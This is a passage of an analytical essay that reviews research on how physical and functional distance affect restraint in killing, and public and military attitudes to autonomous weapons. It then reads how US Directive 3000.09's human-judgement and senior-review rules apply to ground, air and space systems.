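In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless somebody sacrifices one other person. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) had people in New York and Boston each read one of four versions, in which a bystander called Joe can stop the trolley by making a man fall from a footbridge onto the track. Joe pushes the man by hand, pushes him with a pole, opens a trapdoor with a switch while standing next to him, or opens it with a switch from far away. Participants rated how acceptable Joe's action was on a nine-point scale.

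People disapproved modestly more of pushing the victim with a pole than of using the nearby switch, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. But they rated the nearby and distant switches about the same (p = 0.74), so standing next to the victim made no detectable difference by itself. Greene and colleagues attributed the greater disapproval of the pole to "personal force", meaning force on the victim that comes from the agent's own muscles.

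Under this definition, firing a gun does not count as personal force, because an explosion propels the bullet. A soldier with a bayonet uses personal force, but a rifleman at five metres does not, and neither does a drone pilot on another continent. If personal force explains why people recoil from killing, armies lost most of that restraint when they adopted firearms, and AI removes very little of what remains.

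The personal-force effect has held up well. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, tested it on 27,502 people in 45 countries and found it in Western, Southern and Eastern groups of countries. The researchers excluded 80.6 percent of participants from the main analysis, often for already knowing the trolley problem, but still found the effect when they included them. The evidence for a second claim from 2009, that personal force matters mainly when the agent intends the harm, was clear in the West and less certain elsewhere. *Pushing moral buttons*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a smaller 2024 attempt as mixed, though that study also found the personal-force effect.

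The evidence that nearness alone does not matter is weaker. Bago and colleagues did not retest this finding, and a PsyPost headline about newer work by Federica Alfeo and colleagues, *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas*, suggests the opposite. These studies also ask people to judge someone else's actions in a far-fetched story, which may not predict what they would do themselves.

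Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes an experiment measuring behaviour by Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge. He showed 317 students a machine that appeared to grind up ladybirds, gave each student ten, and asked them to kill at least two. Some students sat two feet from the machine, while others worked from another room and saw and heard it over a video link. The machine was fake and killed no ladybirds.

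The remote students killed more than those in the room with the machine. Rutchick had told some of the remote students that the machine was fairly near and others that it was on the far side of the country, but this made no significant difference. CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) reports that this surprised him. It fits the Polish result, where a wall was enough to have an effect. Leaving the room seems to weaken restraint, and being several thousand kilometres further away seems to add little. If so, a crew in a bunker behind the front line and a crew controlling a satellite are in much the same psychological position, and it makes little sense to increase oversight with distance.

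Remote students with a video link still showed less restraint than those in the room, which is evidence against the idea that a camera makes up for absence. But the students saw a ladybird on a conveyor belt and did not watch it for hours, whereas a military operator may watch a person for that long and see them talk to neighbours. The same research group has since published a follow-up on emotions, *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (Katz, McManus and colleagues, 2026), but a replication by another laboratory would be more valuable.

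### One face, many numbers and a blank

Most research on vividness is about charity. In a 2007 experiment that showed the identifiable-victim effect, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic let people donate part of five dollars they had just earned. People who read about one hungry girl, Rokia, and saw her photograph gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14.

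Psychic numbing is the related tendency for concern to grow much more slowly than the number of victims. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found in 1997 that people thought it less worthwhile to save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 250,000 than in a camp of 11,000.

Later research has weakened the evidence for the identifiable-victim effect, in which one identified person moves people more than statistics about many. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of about 0.05, which is very small. In 2023, Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect. The effect may sometimes occur, but weapons policy should not depend on its size.

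In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024) asked 464 Americans whether a pilot should fire a missile at a farmhouse containing a maker of chemical weapons for the Islamic State and one other person, who would also die. When the other person was an innocent farmer, 24.2 percent said yes, compared with 77.9 percent when he was an enemy soldier and 58.5 percent when nothing was known about him. A repeat in 2020 gave a similar pattern.

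Some increase is reasonable, since an unknown person might be a fighter. But the answers imply quite a strong suspicion. If support rises in proportion to the probability $q$ that the bystander is an enemy soldier, then

$$24.2 + q\,(77.9 - 24.2) = 58.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.64$$

On average, participants answered as if the unknown man was more likely than not to be a soldier. Additional Protocol I requires that a person be presumed a civilian when there is doubt. Participants also rated the man as more deserving of death than any of the civilians the researchers described, including one who supported the Islamic State.

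The participants were online volunteers, and trained pilots may do better. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that a sparse display keeps an operator neutral. A person who appears as a grey shape on a thermal camera is an unidentified bystander. If operators assume that such a person is guilty, a clearer picture corrects an error, and so might an on-screen reminder that nobody has established who the person is.

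In *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, Lushenko (2025) reports a similar pattern from his earlier surveys, in which support for American drone strikes was highest among people who had learned least about the target. He also notes that researchers had not tested the popular claim that remote weapons win public support by dehumanising their targets.

### Grossman and the drone crews

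The best-known account of distance and killing comes from Dave Grossman, a former U.S. Army officer who taught psychology at West Point. In *On Killing* (1995), he argued that most people strongly resist killing another person, and that this resistance weakens with distance. Killing is hardest with bare hands or a bayonet, he said, easier with a rifle, and easiest from a bomber or with artillery. He wrote that he had found no cases of people at the longest ranges refusing to kill or suffering psychiatric trauma from having killed.

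Much of his evidence for the resistance itself came from S. L. A. Marshall, an Army historian who claimed in 1947 that no more than about a quarter of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in battle, even when they had the chance. Marshall said he based this figure on interviews with companies after combat. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller found no sign in Marshall's surviving notes that he had collected such statistics, and an officer who had accompanied Marshall did not remember him asking who had fired. The historian Robert Engen later examined questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers filled in during the war and found little evidence of men refusing to shoot.

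Marshall's ratio is therefore very weak evidence. Grossman's claim about distance still has support from the Polish experiment and the ladybird study, which do not depend on Marshall. But they support a cruder version of the claim, in which being present matters but how far away an absent person is may not. They also do not show that ordinary soldiers are reluctant to fire at an enemy who is shooting at them.

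Drone crews are hard to fit into Grossman's account because they kill from farther away than any bomber crew and then see the result. *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement*, a study of a virtual shooting task, cites an Air Force survey in which 4 percent of drone operators screened positive for a heightened risk of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with estimates of 12 to 17 percent for veterans of close combat in Iraq or Afghanistan. This looks like good evidence that killing remotely does less psychological harm to the killer.

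Comparing drone pilots with close-combat veterans does not isolate the effect of killing, because the veterans had also feared for their own lives and seen friends die. Pilots of crewed aircraft are a fairer comparison. In 2013 Jean Otto and Bryant Webber, of the American military's health surveillance centre, found that the two groups of Air Force pilots had similar rates of mental-health diagnoses after adjusting for differences such as age and earlier deployments. Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of killing, since drone pilots also work odd shifts and go home to their families afterwards.

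A PTSD screen can also miss moral injury, which Enemark, in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, considers the more relevant harm. Moral injury is lasting distress at having done something that violates one's own moral beliefs, and it does not require the person to have been in danger. *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021), which draws on interviews with French drone crews and years of contact with them, calls it a myth that distance makes crews indifferent and killing easier. The crews are in the best position to know, but they also have an obvious reason to reject being portrayed as video-game players. France also bases its drone pilots in the region where they fight, so their experience may not apply to crews who fly from Nevada. *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* warns against stereotyping drone operators as either traumatised heroes or trigger-happy men with joysticks.

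An operator's distress after a strike is weak evidence of how much restraint he showed before it. He can feel terrible about every strike and still carry out all of them, or feel fine because he refused the doubtful ones. To know whether distance leads to worse decisions, researchers would have to compare how often near and distant crews attack the wrong people in similar situations, and none of these studies does that.

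Nagel and Waldmann's *On having very long arms* used 20 experiments to examine why people think someone has a stronger duty to help a victim when their means of helping are nearby, even if they are far away themselves. People may therefore think the operator of a robot beside a wounded man has a stronger duty to help him than an artillery crew a few kilometres away. This tendency may also help explain why a distant crew can feel involved.

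### Two conclusions about oversight

Some writers infer that remote operations need more formal oversight. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* traces one version of this argument to the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who thought that moral inhibitions depend on physical closeness and may not work at a distance. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, add that autonomy widens the gap in time, space and understanding between a decision to use force and its consequences. If hesitation normally prevents some wrongful killings and distance removes it, armed forces have to replace it with rules, reviews and approval by a second person. By this reasoning, space crews would need the most formal oversight, since nothing in their control room would make them hesitate.

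The assumption that natural restraint mostly prevents mistakes is weak, because people close to violence are also frightened, tired and angry. Ramos's Rangers were on the same mountain as the men they shot, and being close did not help. A distant operator feels less restraint but also does not fear dying, and which difference matters more probably depends on the situation. Someone at a checkpoint may need protection from panic, while someone jamming a satellite may need a reminder that people depend on it. The two settings therefore call for different safeguards, but this does not settle which needs more.

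Other people start from the same psychology but distrust the feelings. Violence on the ground produces bodies, witnesses and video, so it attracts inquiries and campaigns. Larger harms that nobody can film attract less. Suppose that an error by an armed robot would kill two people on camera, and that an error by a satellite jammer would raise the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 5 million people who rely on the signal. The expected number of deaths from the jammer is

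$$5{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 50$$

but nobody could say afterwards which 50 people would have lived. A government that followed public outrage would watch the robot and neglect the jammer. The same goes for functional distance. Software that puts the wrong names on a target list may cause more deaths than a robot does, but by the time anyone dies, an analyst, a commander and a pilot have each done something, and the software seems like a minor part of the story.

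This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from donors and survey volunteers, and the identifiable-victim effect it relies on is weak. Ground operations also get so much attention for a more legitimate reason, which is that weapons kill people there every day, whereas the 50 deaths from the jammer are an estimate that could easily be off by a factor of ten.

Both arguments imply that armed forces should pay more attention to remote operations, but they support different remedies. People who value the hesitation lost at a distance would give operators better cameras and make them look at the aftermath. Those who distrust that hesitation would have operators and governments rely on estimates of harm, and would worry that better cameras distort judgement further.

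### Whether vividness is a reason or a bias

The argument for calling the effect of vividness a bias is that a child's death is equally bad whether or not a camera shows it. If an officer refuses a strike after watching the video but approves an identical one after reading a report, at least one of those decisions is wrong, and the difference between them has nothing to do with the people who would die. A camera can also leave out part of the situation, showing a man in a doorway with his children but not the soldiers he may be about to ambush, so a vivid view can make the wrong choice feel humane.

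Vividness does not always restrain people. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, found that seeing victims as less than human makes people more willing to hurt them for gain, but not more willing to hurt them as punishment they seem to deserve. An operator who wants to punish a bomb-maker may want him to be fully human and able to suffer, so seeing the man's face might not make the operator hesitate at all.

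The usual reply is that feeling can be a way of understanding. An officer who reads "two children present" knows they are there, but may not take in what that means until he sees them. Similarly, we would not normally say that a surgeon who has met her patient is more biased than one who has only read the file.

Separating the information in a picture from its emotional force resolves some of the disagreement. Hours of video may show that the man is a farmer, that he limps, and that a school bus stops at his gate at three. Those are ordinary reasons to hold fire, and a written report could include them too. The farmhouse experiment is mostly about this kind of vividness, and the detail moved people towards the law. The remaining dispute is about cases where both officers have the same facts but only one has seen the children. The bias argument seems stronger when the officer is choosing between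 two groups and can see only one, while the reply seems stronger when the risk is that he will not think about anybody.

For each attack on a person, an armed force could require a view clear enough to identify the target and a second reviewer who reads a written summary covering people outside the camera's view. It should base decisions about how much testing and supervision each type of system gets on estimated harm, because in those decisions vivid cases draw attention away from the others.

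### The dignity argument

One objection to autonomous weapons is that people must make life-and-death decisions themselves, partly to recognise the dignity of those affected. This objection would apply even if the weapons never hit the wrong person. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised it in 2013, and Emily Defina, a legal adviser to the ICRC, makes it in *Operationalising human control*, published by Grounded Curiosity.

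The argument is that every person's life has a worth that anyone deciding to end it ought to take into account, which requires understanding what a death is. A machine that matches a shape to a pattern cannot understand this, so when it selects a man and kills him, nobody has considered him as a person. This wrongs him even if he is an enemy soldier and the attack is lawful. On this view, what a human operator sees on the screen matters beyond the information it provides, because looking at someone before killing him is part of what the operator owes him.

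Artillery crews firing at coordinates have long killed soldiers without considering them as individuals, and few people think that shelling violates soldiers' dignity in some special way. This is a difficulty for the argument that autonomous weapons do. A defender of that argument can answer that an autonomous weapon selects a particular man and kills him on the basis of a sensor reading, whereas a shell hits whoever is in the area. That difference is real, but it is not clear why being selected by a sensor is worse for the man than being in a grid square that is shelled.

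Humans can consider their victims and still kill them with contempt, which seems no more respectful than a machine's indifference. If a machine made fewer mistakes, insisting on a human decision for the sake of dignity would mean that more civilians died, and most civilians would presumably rather survive than have a human make the decision. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who is critical of autonomous weapons, has warned their opponents against relying on dignity alone, partly because people mean such different things by it.

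If the argument works, it applies only to weapons that select people as targets, not to all military AI. It would not cover a tank's protection system shooting down a rocket or an interceptor chasing a drone. It would apply equally to a robot on a street and an aircraft above it. Boulanin and colleagues similarly say that ethical concerns may demand additional limits on autonomous weapons designed or used against people.

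The dignity argument also requires more of the human than most human-in-the-loop rules do. An officer who approves forty names from a ranked list in two minutes has an average of three seconds for each. He is in the loop, but he has hardly considered any of the forty as a person, which under the dignity argument is almost as wrong as leaving him out.

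## What publics and soldiers think about oversight

No survey seems to have measured how much human oversight people want on the ground, in the air and in space while keeping everything else the same. One study of American officers varied the domain, but it measured trust. Several studies of the public covered autonomy, but none separated the domains.

### American officers and the domain

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of the Army using a new AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in the technology. Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The descriptions randomly varied nine attributes: the platform (ground, air or space), purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian deaths, soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other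 countries had the technology.

In Lushenko's study, officers' trust in AI was around 0.65 for all three platforms, and one officer wrote that the "domain was unimportant". Lushenko had expected officers to trust ground-based AI most, because ground combat is vivid and leaders give more weight to vivid information. But it isn't obvious why vividness should raise trust in a machine instead of lowering it, so we can't learn much about vividness itself from this result.

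It also reveals little about oversight, because trust here means expecting the technology to perform reliably. An officer could trust a missile-defence battery and an armed robot equally, yet want a person to approve only the robot's shots. To test for that, Lushenko would have to check whether full autonomy reduces trust more in one domain than in another. The article's main text reports how autonomy and purpose jointly affect trust, but not how autonomy and platform do.

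The survey was probably too small for that test anyway. Lushenko's account for the Modern War Institute puts it at nearly 100 usable responses and just over 800 ratings, from a sample that does not represent the military as a whole. The average for each level of autonomy has a margin of error of about 0.03. Splitting the ratings by platform leaves a third as many in each group, and comparing the effect of autonomy in two domains takes four such groups. If the ratings are roughly independent, the margin becomes

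$$0.03 \times \sqrt{3} \times \sqrt{4} \approx 0.10$$

Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with control shared between human and machine. The survey could reliably detect a difference between domains only if it was about as large as that effect.

Officers' trust averaged 0.68 under shared control and 0.59 under full autonomy, and full autonomy lowered trust more when the purpose was a strike. But officers also trusted manually operated AI less than AI under shared control, so they did not simply want as much human control as possible. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation. The highest number of civilian deaths lowered it by 0.31, more than three times the effect of full autonomy, though the difference would presumably have been smaller if the study had tested a narrower range of deaths.

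The article presents this as evidence about AI in strategic decisions. But the officers read about a technology's platform, precision and casualty count. The Modern War Institute account describes the same survey as a study of trust on the battlefield, which seems the more natural reading.

Lushenko repeated the survey with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior war-college officers did, and they were more willing to accept inaccurate AI when it contributed most to the mission. They are also more likely than those officers to operate such systems themselves.

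A 2022 survey of software engineers by RAND, an American research organisation, varied how far the AI was from the battlefield, how destructive its action was and how closely people oversaw it. This comes close to comparing ground, air and space operations, but distance from the battlefield is not the same as domain, since a supply depot and a satellite can both be far from the fighting.

### Six military uses in nine countries

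The largest recent survey of the public comes from Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*. Early in 2026 the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses were lethal and three were not, and within each set the AI had a progressively larger role. These are the average ratings in four of the countries:

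| What the AI does | Category | UK | Germany | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Non-lethal, decision support | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.19 |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes | Non-lethal, human in the loop | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.08 | 5.10 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Non-lethal, autonomous | 4.71 | 4.91 | 5.06 | 5.14 |
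| Identifies possible targets for air strikes | Lethal, decision support | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.03 | 5.04 |
| Suggests attack options during combat | Lethal, human in the loop | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.93 |
| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | Lethal, autonomous | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.42 | 4.65 |

In all nine countries people rated the lethal uses lower on average than the non-lethal ones, and the autonomous lethal system lowest of all. Even so, only the British average for that system fell below 4, the middle of the scale. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, which is wrong for a scale from 1 to 7.)

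Lethality and autonomy together lowered support by more than the sum of their separate effects. Take evacuation routes as the starting point for the UK. Switching to a lethal use with a human in the loop costs 0.49 points, and switching to an autonomous non-lethal use costs 0.23. If the two effects simply added up, the autonomous lethal system would score

$$4.94 - 0.49 - 0.23 = 4.22$$

It actually scored 3.89, which is 0.33 lower. The same calculation gives a shortfall of 0.3 to 0.5 points in the other three countries. So people seem to mind the absence of a human much more when the machine can kill.

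The wording may account for some of this. Only the question about destroying enemy units included the words "without human intervention". The question about disrupting communications described the drones as controlled by an AI system, and some people may have pictured an operator watching them. The question about destroying enemy units also didn't specify whether the units were soldiers, tanks or drones, so people who would let a machine destroy a drone but not kill a person had no way to say so.

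The survey also doesn't show whether opinions on oversight depend on domain. Analysis of satellite images scored highest in these four countries and the battlefield weapon lowest, but the weapon acts alone and analysing images doesn't kill anyone, so the gap may not reflect a preference for looser control in space. A fair comparison would need to include a satellite that attacks and a ground robot that carries supplies.

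People also object more strongly to autonomous weapons in principle than when they judge a particular system. In these four countries, average agreement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control was above 6 out of 7. Yet the same people gave a rating near the middle of the scale to a weapon that does roughly this. The question called it a "defence system", which probably raised the rating.

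Jungherr and colleagues found that this principled opposition did not predict people's average support across the six uses, though it did predict lower support for the autonomous lethal system. The best predictor of overall support was believing that AI benefits society, followed by greater willingness to use military force. People who saw more danger in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may think their own country should have such a powerful technology.

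Many people had no settled view. Respondents could say they were unable to judge a use, and only 567 of the 1,000 people in France rated all six. Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) warned about such unformed opinions. It also warned that polls about autonomous weapons mix up views on autonomy with views on weapons, because someone who opposes all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones. The nine-country survey partly avoids the second problem by comparing several lethal uses.

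### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

For *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues asked 999 American adults in June 2022 to choose between two weapons. Participants read about a United Nations-backed force that had found a suspected insurgent training camp in a Nigerian village. The commander could attack with a drone whose pilot chose the target, or with one that chose the target by itself.

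The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of the story. One gave no information about errors. Another said both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and a third added that officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths. In the other two, the piloted drone was either somewhat or much more likely to make that mistake.

With no information about errors, only 7 percent preferred the autonomous drone. Saying that the risks were equal roughly doubled the odds of choosing it, and saying that it was somewhat safer multiplied the odds by about ten again. Odds are the share who choose something divided by the share who don't, so these results convert roughly to

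$$\frac{0.07}{0.93} \times 2.0 \approx 0.15 \;\Rightarrow\; 13\% \qquad\qquad 0.15 \times 10.2 \approx 1.5 \;\Rightarrow\; 60\%$$

A fairly small safety advantage raised support from a tiny minority to roughly a majority. A larger advantage added no significant further support, so a sizeable group seems to want a human pilot even if more civilians die.

In a separate survey, 300 people who saw no error rates guessed on average that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target 55 percent of the time and the piloted one 37 percent. People who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone. Beliefs about accuracy therefore seem to explain a lot of the opposition, but not all of it.

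Support for the autonomous drone was no higher in the version with accountable officers than in the otherwise identical version without them. In a third survey, 57 percent of respondents thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for civilians killed by the autonomous drone, but this view did not predict which drone they preferred. *Algorithmic Aversion?* also reports limited evidence that people more concerned about human dignity were less likely to support autonomous weapons.

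Every version of the story has a drone attacking people on the ground, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the domain. But the size of the shift suggests that expected mistakes could easily matter more to people than the platform does.

The pattern does not seem to be limited to Americans. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

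*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments on a representative sample of Americans. Varying how much of the work a human or a machine did had little effect on how reliable people thought the system was. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracy guesses of 55 and 37 percent. Asking people to compare two drones side by side may exaggerate a difference that they would otherwise hardly notice.

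Zwald and colleagues also asked whom people blame when a mistake kills civilians. The more autonomous the machine was, the less people blamed the drone operator, and the less they trusted the operator as a person. The reduced blame is a little reassuring for operators who fear becoming Elish's "moral crumple zone", though military investigators may be less forgiving than the public. Accountability depends on whether people instead blame the commander or the manufacturer, or blame no one.

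### Whether soldiers catch bad advice

Human approval is only useful if the person sometimes says no. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin tested this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university, from a nine-country survey in 2022.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. That is close to the time available for a decision in the ballistic-missile example. An AI or a human analyst then usually gave an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer.

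In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. In trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 percent, adjusted for age, sex and skill at the task. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, whether AI or human, had supposedly been tested extensively.

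Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice at about the same rate, 44.4 percent of trials for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. These figures look doubtful. Each cadet did five easy trials and got AI advice in about 44 percent of them, which makes

$$236 \times 5 \times 0.44 \approx 519$$

The paper describes its analysis as limited to cases where the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the total of 516 trials suggests that the analysis also includes cases where they agreed. A cadet who keeps a correct answer that the AI supports has not rejected its advice, so the true rate of rejecting good advice could be much lower.

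The lower rate of automation bias among cadets seems more reliable, but it may not come from military training. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52 percent, about what they would get by guessing, which would give them good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but it can't account for every difference between American cadets in 2025 and young people from nine countries in 2022.

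The experiment also made it fairly easy to be sceptical, because the advice was wrong about half the time and the correct answer was visible on the screen. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate. A real operator may see a system get hundreds of tracks right before it gets one wrong, and may have no picture to check it against. The experiment also did not test whether cadets would notice a threat that the AI did not mention.

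Another experiment, published in the Australian Army Journal, found that AI advice made no detectable difference. That fits the idea that soldiers do not simply defer to machines, but the experiment may also have missed a real effect.

Training can make soldiers trust AI more or less. The Army had taught the Patriot crews of 2003 to trust their system, and Kahn and colleagues accept that procedures telling soldiers to rely on AI more than its accuracy warrants could cause errors that have little to do with individual bias. A result from West Point classrooms therefore can't show that a missile-defence crew would question its system's output.

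### What opinion can justify

Public opinion is relevant to whether a policy is legitimate. A democratic government that lets machines kill without human approval despite its citizens' objections owes them at least an explanation. Campaigners make a related appeal to the public conscience in treaty talks.

Soldiers' opinions matter more in practice, because troops who distrust a system may not use it. Lushenko's officers might leave a fully autonomous strike weapon switched off. They might also avoid one that needed manual control throughout, because they trusted manual control less than shared control.

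But neither kind of opinion can establish how much oversight is right. The people who guessed that an autonomous drone would choose the wrong target 55 percent of the time had no data, and those who switched to supporting it did so because a researcher gave them an error rate. Their support is a poor reason to remove the pilot if the drone errs more often than they were told, and opposition is a poor reason to keep one if the drone errs less often than people guessed, unless they would still object after learning the facts. Some people evidently would, and a government has to answer them with an argument about killing, because better figures won't satisfy them.

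The people surveyed are also rarely the people at risk. Americans chose which drone should attack a Nigerian village, and the nine-country survey included no country with a war on its own territory. Villagers might care only about which drone makes fewer mistakes, or they might want a pilot who can see them wave. Kryzhanivska reports that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide to kill. This is closer to the view of people near the fighting, but it is one analyst's impression, not a survey.

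## What United States policy and doctrine say

The officers in Lushenko's survey trusted AI about equally on the ground, in the air and in space. The main American rule on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, does not distinguish between the three either. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved a new version in January 2023. Recent documents often call the department the Department of War, a second name it has used since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

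A third version of the directive was due by 3 September 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. No updated text appears to be public as of early December 2026. One could still exist, since the memorandum also provides for a classified annex, and the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best available guide to the rules in force.

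### The standard of human judgment

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that a person has selected. Designers must build both so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require anyone to approve each shot. A commander who chooses the weapon, the area and the moment of release may have exercised enough judgment to meet the standard.

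The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intent. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. The 2012 version limited only the time. The limit on area matters for weapons like LOCAAS, which became riskier as their search area grew. Operators must also be able to see what the system is doing and know how to switch its functions on and off.

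Testers must assume that the enemy will adapt, and they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI with new data. Quick reprogramming would help if an enemy replaced his white van with a blue one, but only after someone noticed the change.

The glossary allows for some mistakes. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, which does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. Santoro wants the military to settle this trade-off between two kinds of error in advance. The directive doesn't set the acceptable level, so the people who approve each weapon have to choose it.

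The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise applied equally to bombers, submarines and missiles in silos because it was based on how terrible a mistake would be.

### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, once before formal development and again before forces receive it. Each time, three officials must agree: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary responsible for research (at the first review) or acquisition (at the second). They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary can waive this senior review.

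The officials approve a type of weapon and may never learn where it is used years later. Outsiders also can't easily tell how strict the officials are. A Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

Four groups of weapons don't need senior review, though the directive's other requirements still apply to them:

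1. Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
2. Supervised autonomous weapons that attack equipment to defend crewed platforms, or bases with people on them, against urgent or massed attacks.
3. Supervised autonomous weapons that attack equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels.
4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Kinetic force means physical impact or explosion, so this group includes some jammers.

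The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, mines, or munitions that an operator steers by hand. A mine like CAPTOR would therefore be exempt, even though no one controls it after activation, while a weapon like LOCAAS would need approval from the three officials.

Whether a weapon is being used autonomously depends largely on what counts as selecting a target. An operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general type of aircraft. A crew that approves firing on 25 drones in one raid has selected the targets, so the use is semi-autonomous. If the crew sets the battery to shoot down anything that looks like a Geran drone, the battery is selecting the targets and the use is autonomous.

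The limit to equipment, or "materiel" in the directive's wording, excludes weapons that target people. The directive leaves the word's meaning to the Pentagon's dictionary, but a military aircraft presumably counts as equipment even with a crew aboard. If so, the limit does not protect the crew, and the second exemption covers a Patriot battery that mistakes a Tornado jet for a missile. The exemption does not require targets to be unoccupied, although the best argument for letting software shoot down missiles and drones is that nobody is aboard them.

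A "supervised" weapon may also fire before its operator can intervene, since the operator need only be able to do so before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". Suppose that a battery fires an interceptor every four seconds and its operator needs twelve seconds to notice a mistake and stop it. Three interceptors will have left by then. This wastes money if the targets were decoys, but it may kill three crews if they were friendly aircraft. A tank's active protection system is the extreme case, since it completes an interception in a third of a second, too fast for anyone to stop. It fits the exemption only because its operator can switch it off before the next interception.

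The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is the hardest to defend. Weapons that protect people are exempt only against urgent or massed attacks, but the text sets no such condition for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. This is backwards, because a robot can often wait when a crew may not be able to. Limiting the exemption to equipment targets removes the worst danger, since a robot that shoots back at people still needs senior approval. But a robot that defends itself against an approaching lorry might not need approval, even though the lorry probably has a driver.

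### How the rules fall on ground, air and space systems

The 2023 text names space as a setting only in its glossary, which defines a remotely operated platform as an "air, land, surface, subsurface, or space platform" that someone controls from elsewhere. The rules therefore reach armed satellites, but there is no separate standard for them. Applied to the kinds of system that forces use in each domain, the text seems to give these results:

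| System | Domain | Senior review? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed robot whose operator approves each shot | Ground | No | A person selects the target |
| Armed robot that selects people to shoot | Ground | Yes | Its targets are people |
| Tank's active protection system | Ground | No | It defends a crew against projectiles |
| Patriot defending a base in automatic mode | Ground and air | No | It defends people against an urgent attack |
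| Drone that homes in on a vehicle its pilot marked | Air | No | A person selected the target |
| Drone that searches for vehicles to attack | Air | Yes | It selects targets and is not defending anything |
| Jammer that chooses which satellites to jam | Space | No | Its force is non-lethal and non-kinetic |
| Orbital interceptor that selects missiles to attack | Space | Probably | Defending a whole country is hardly "local defense" |
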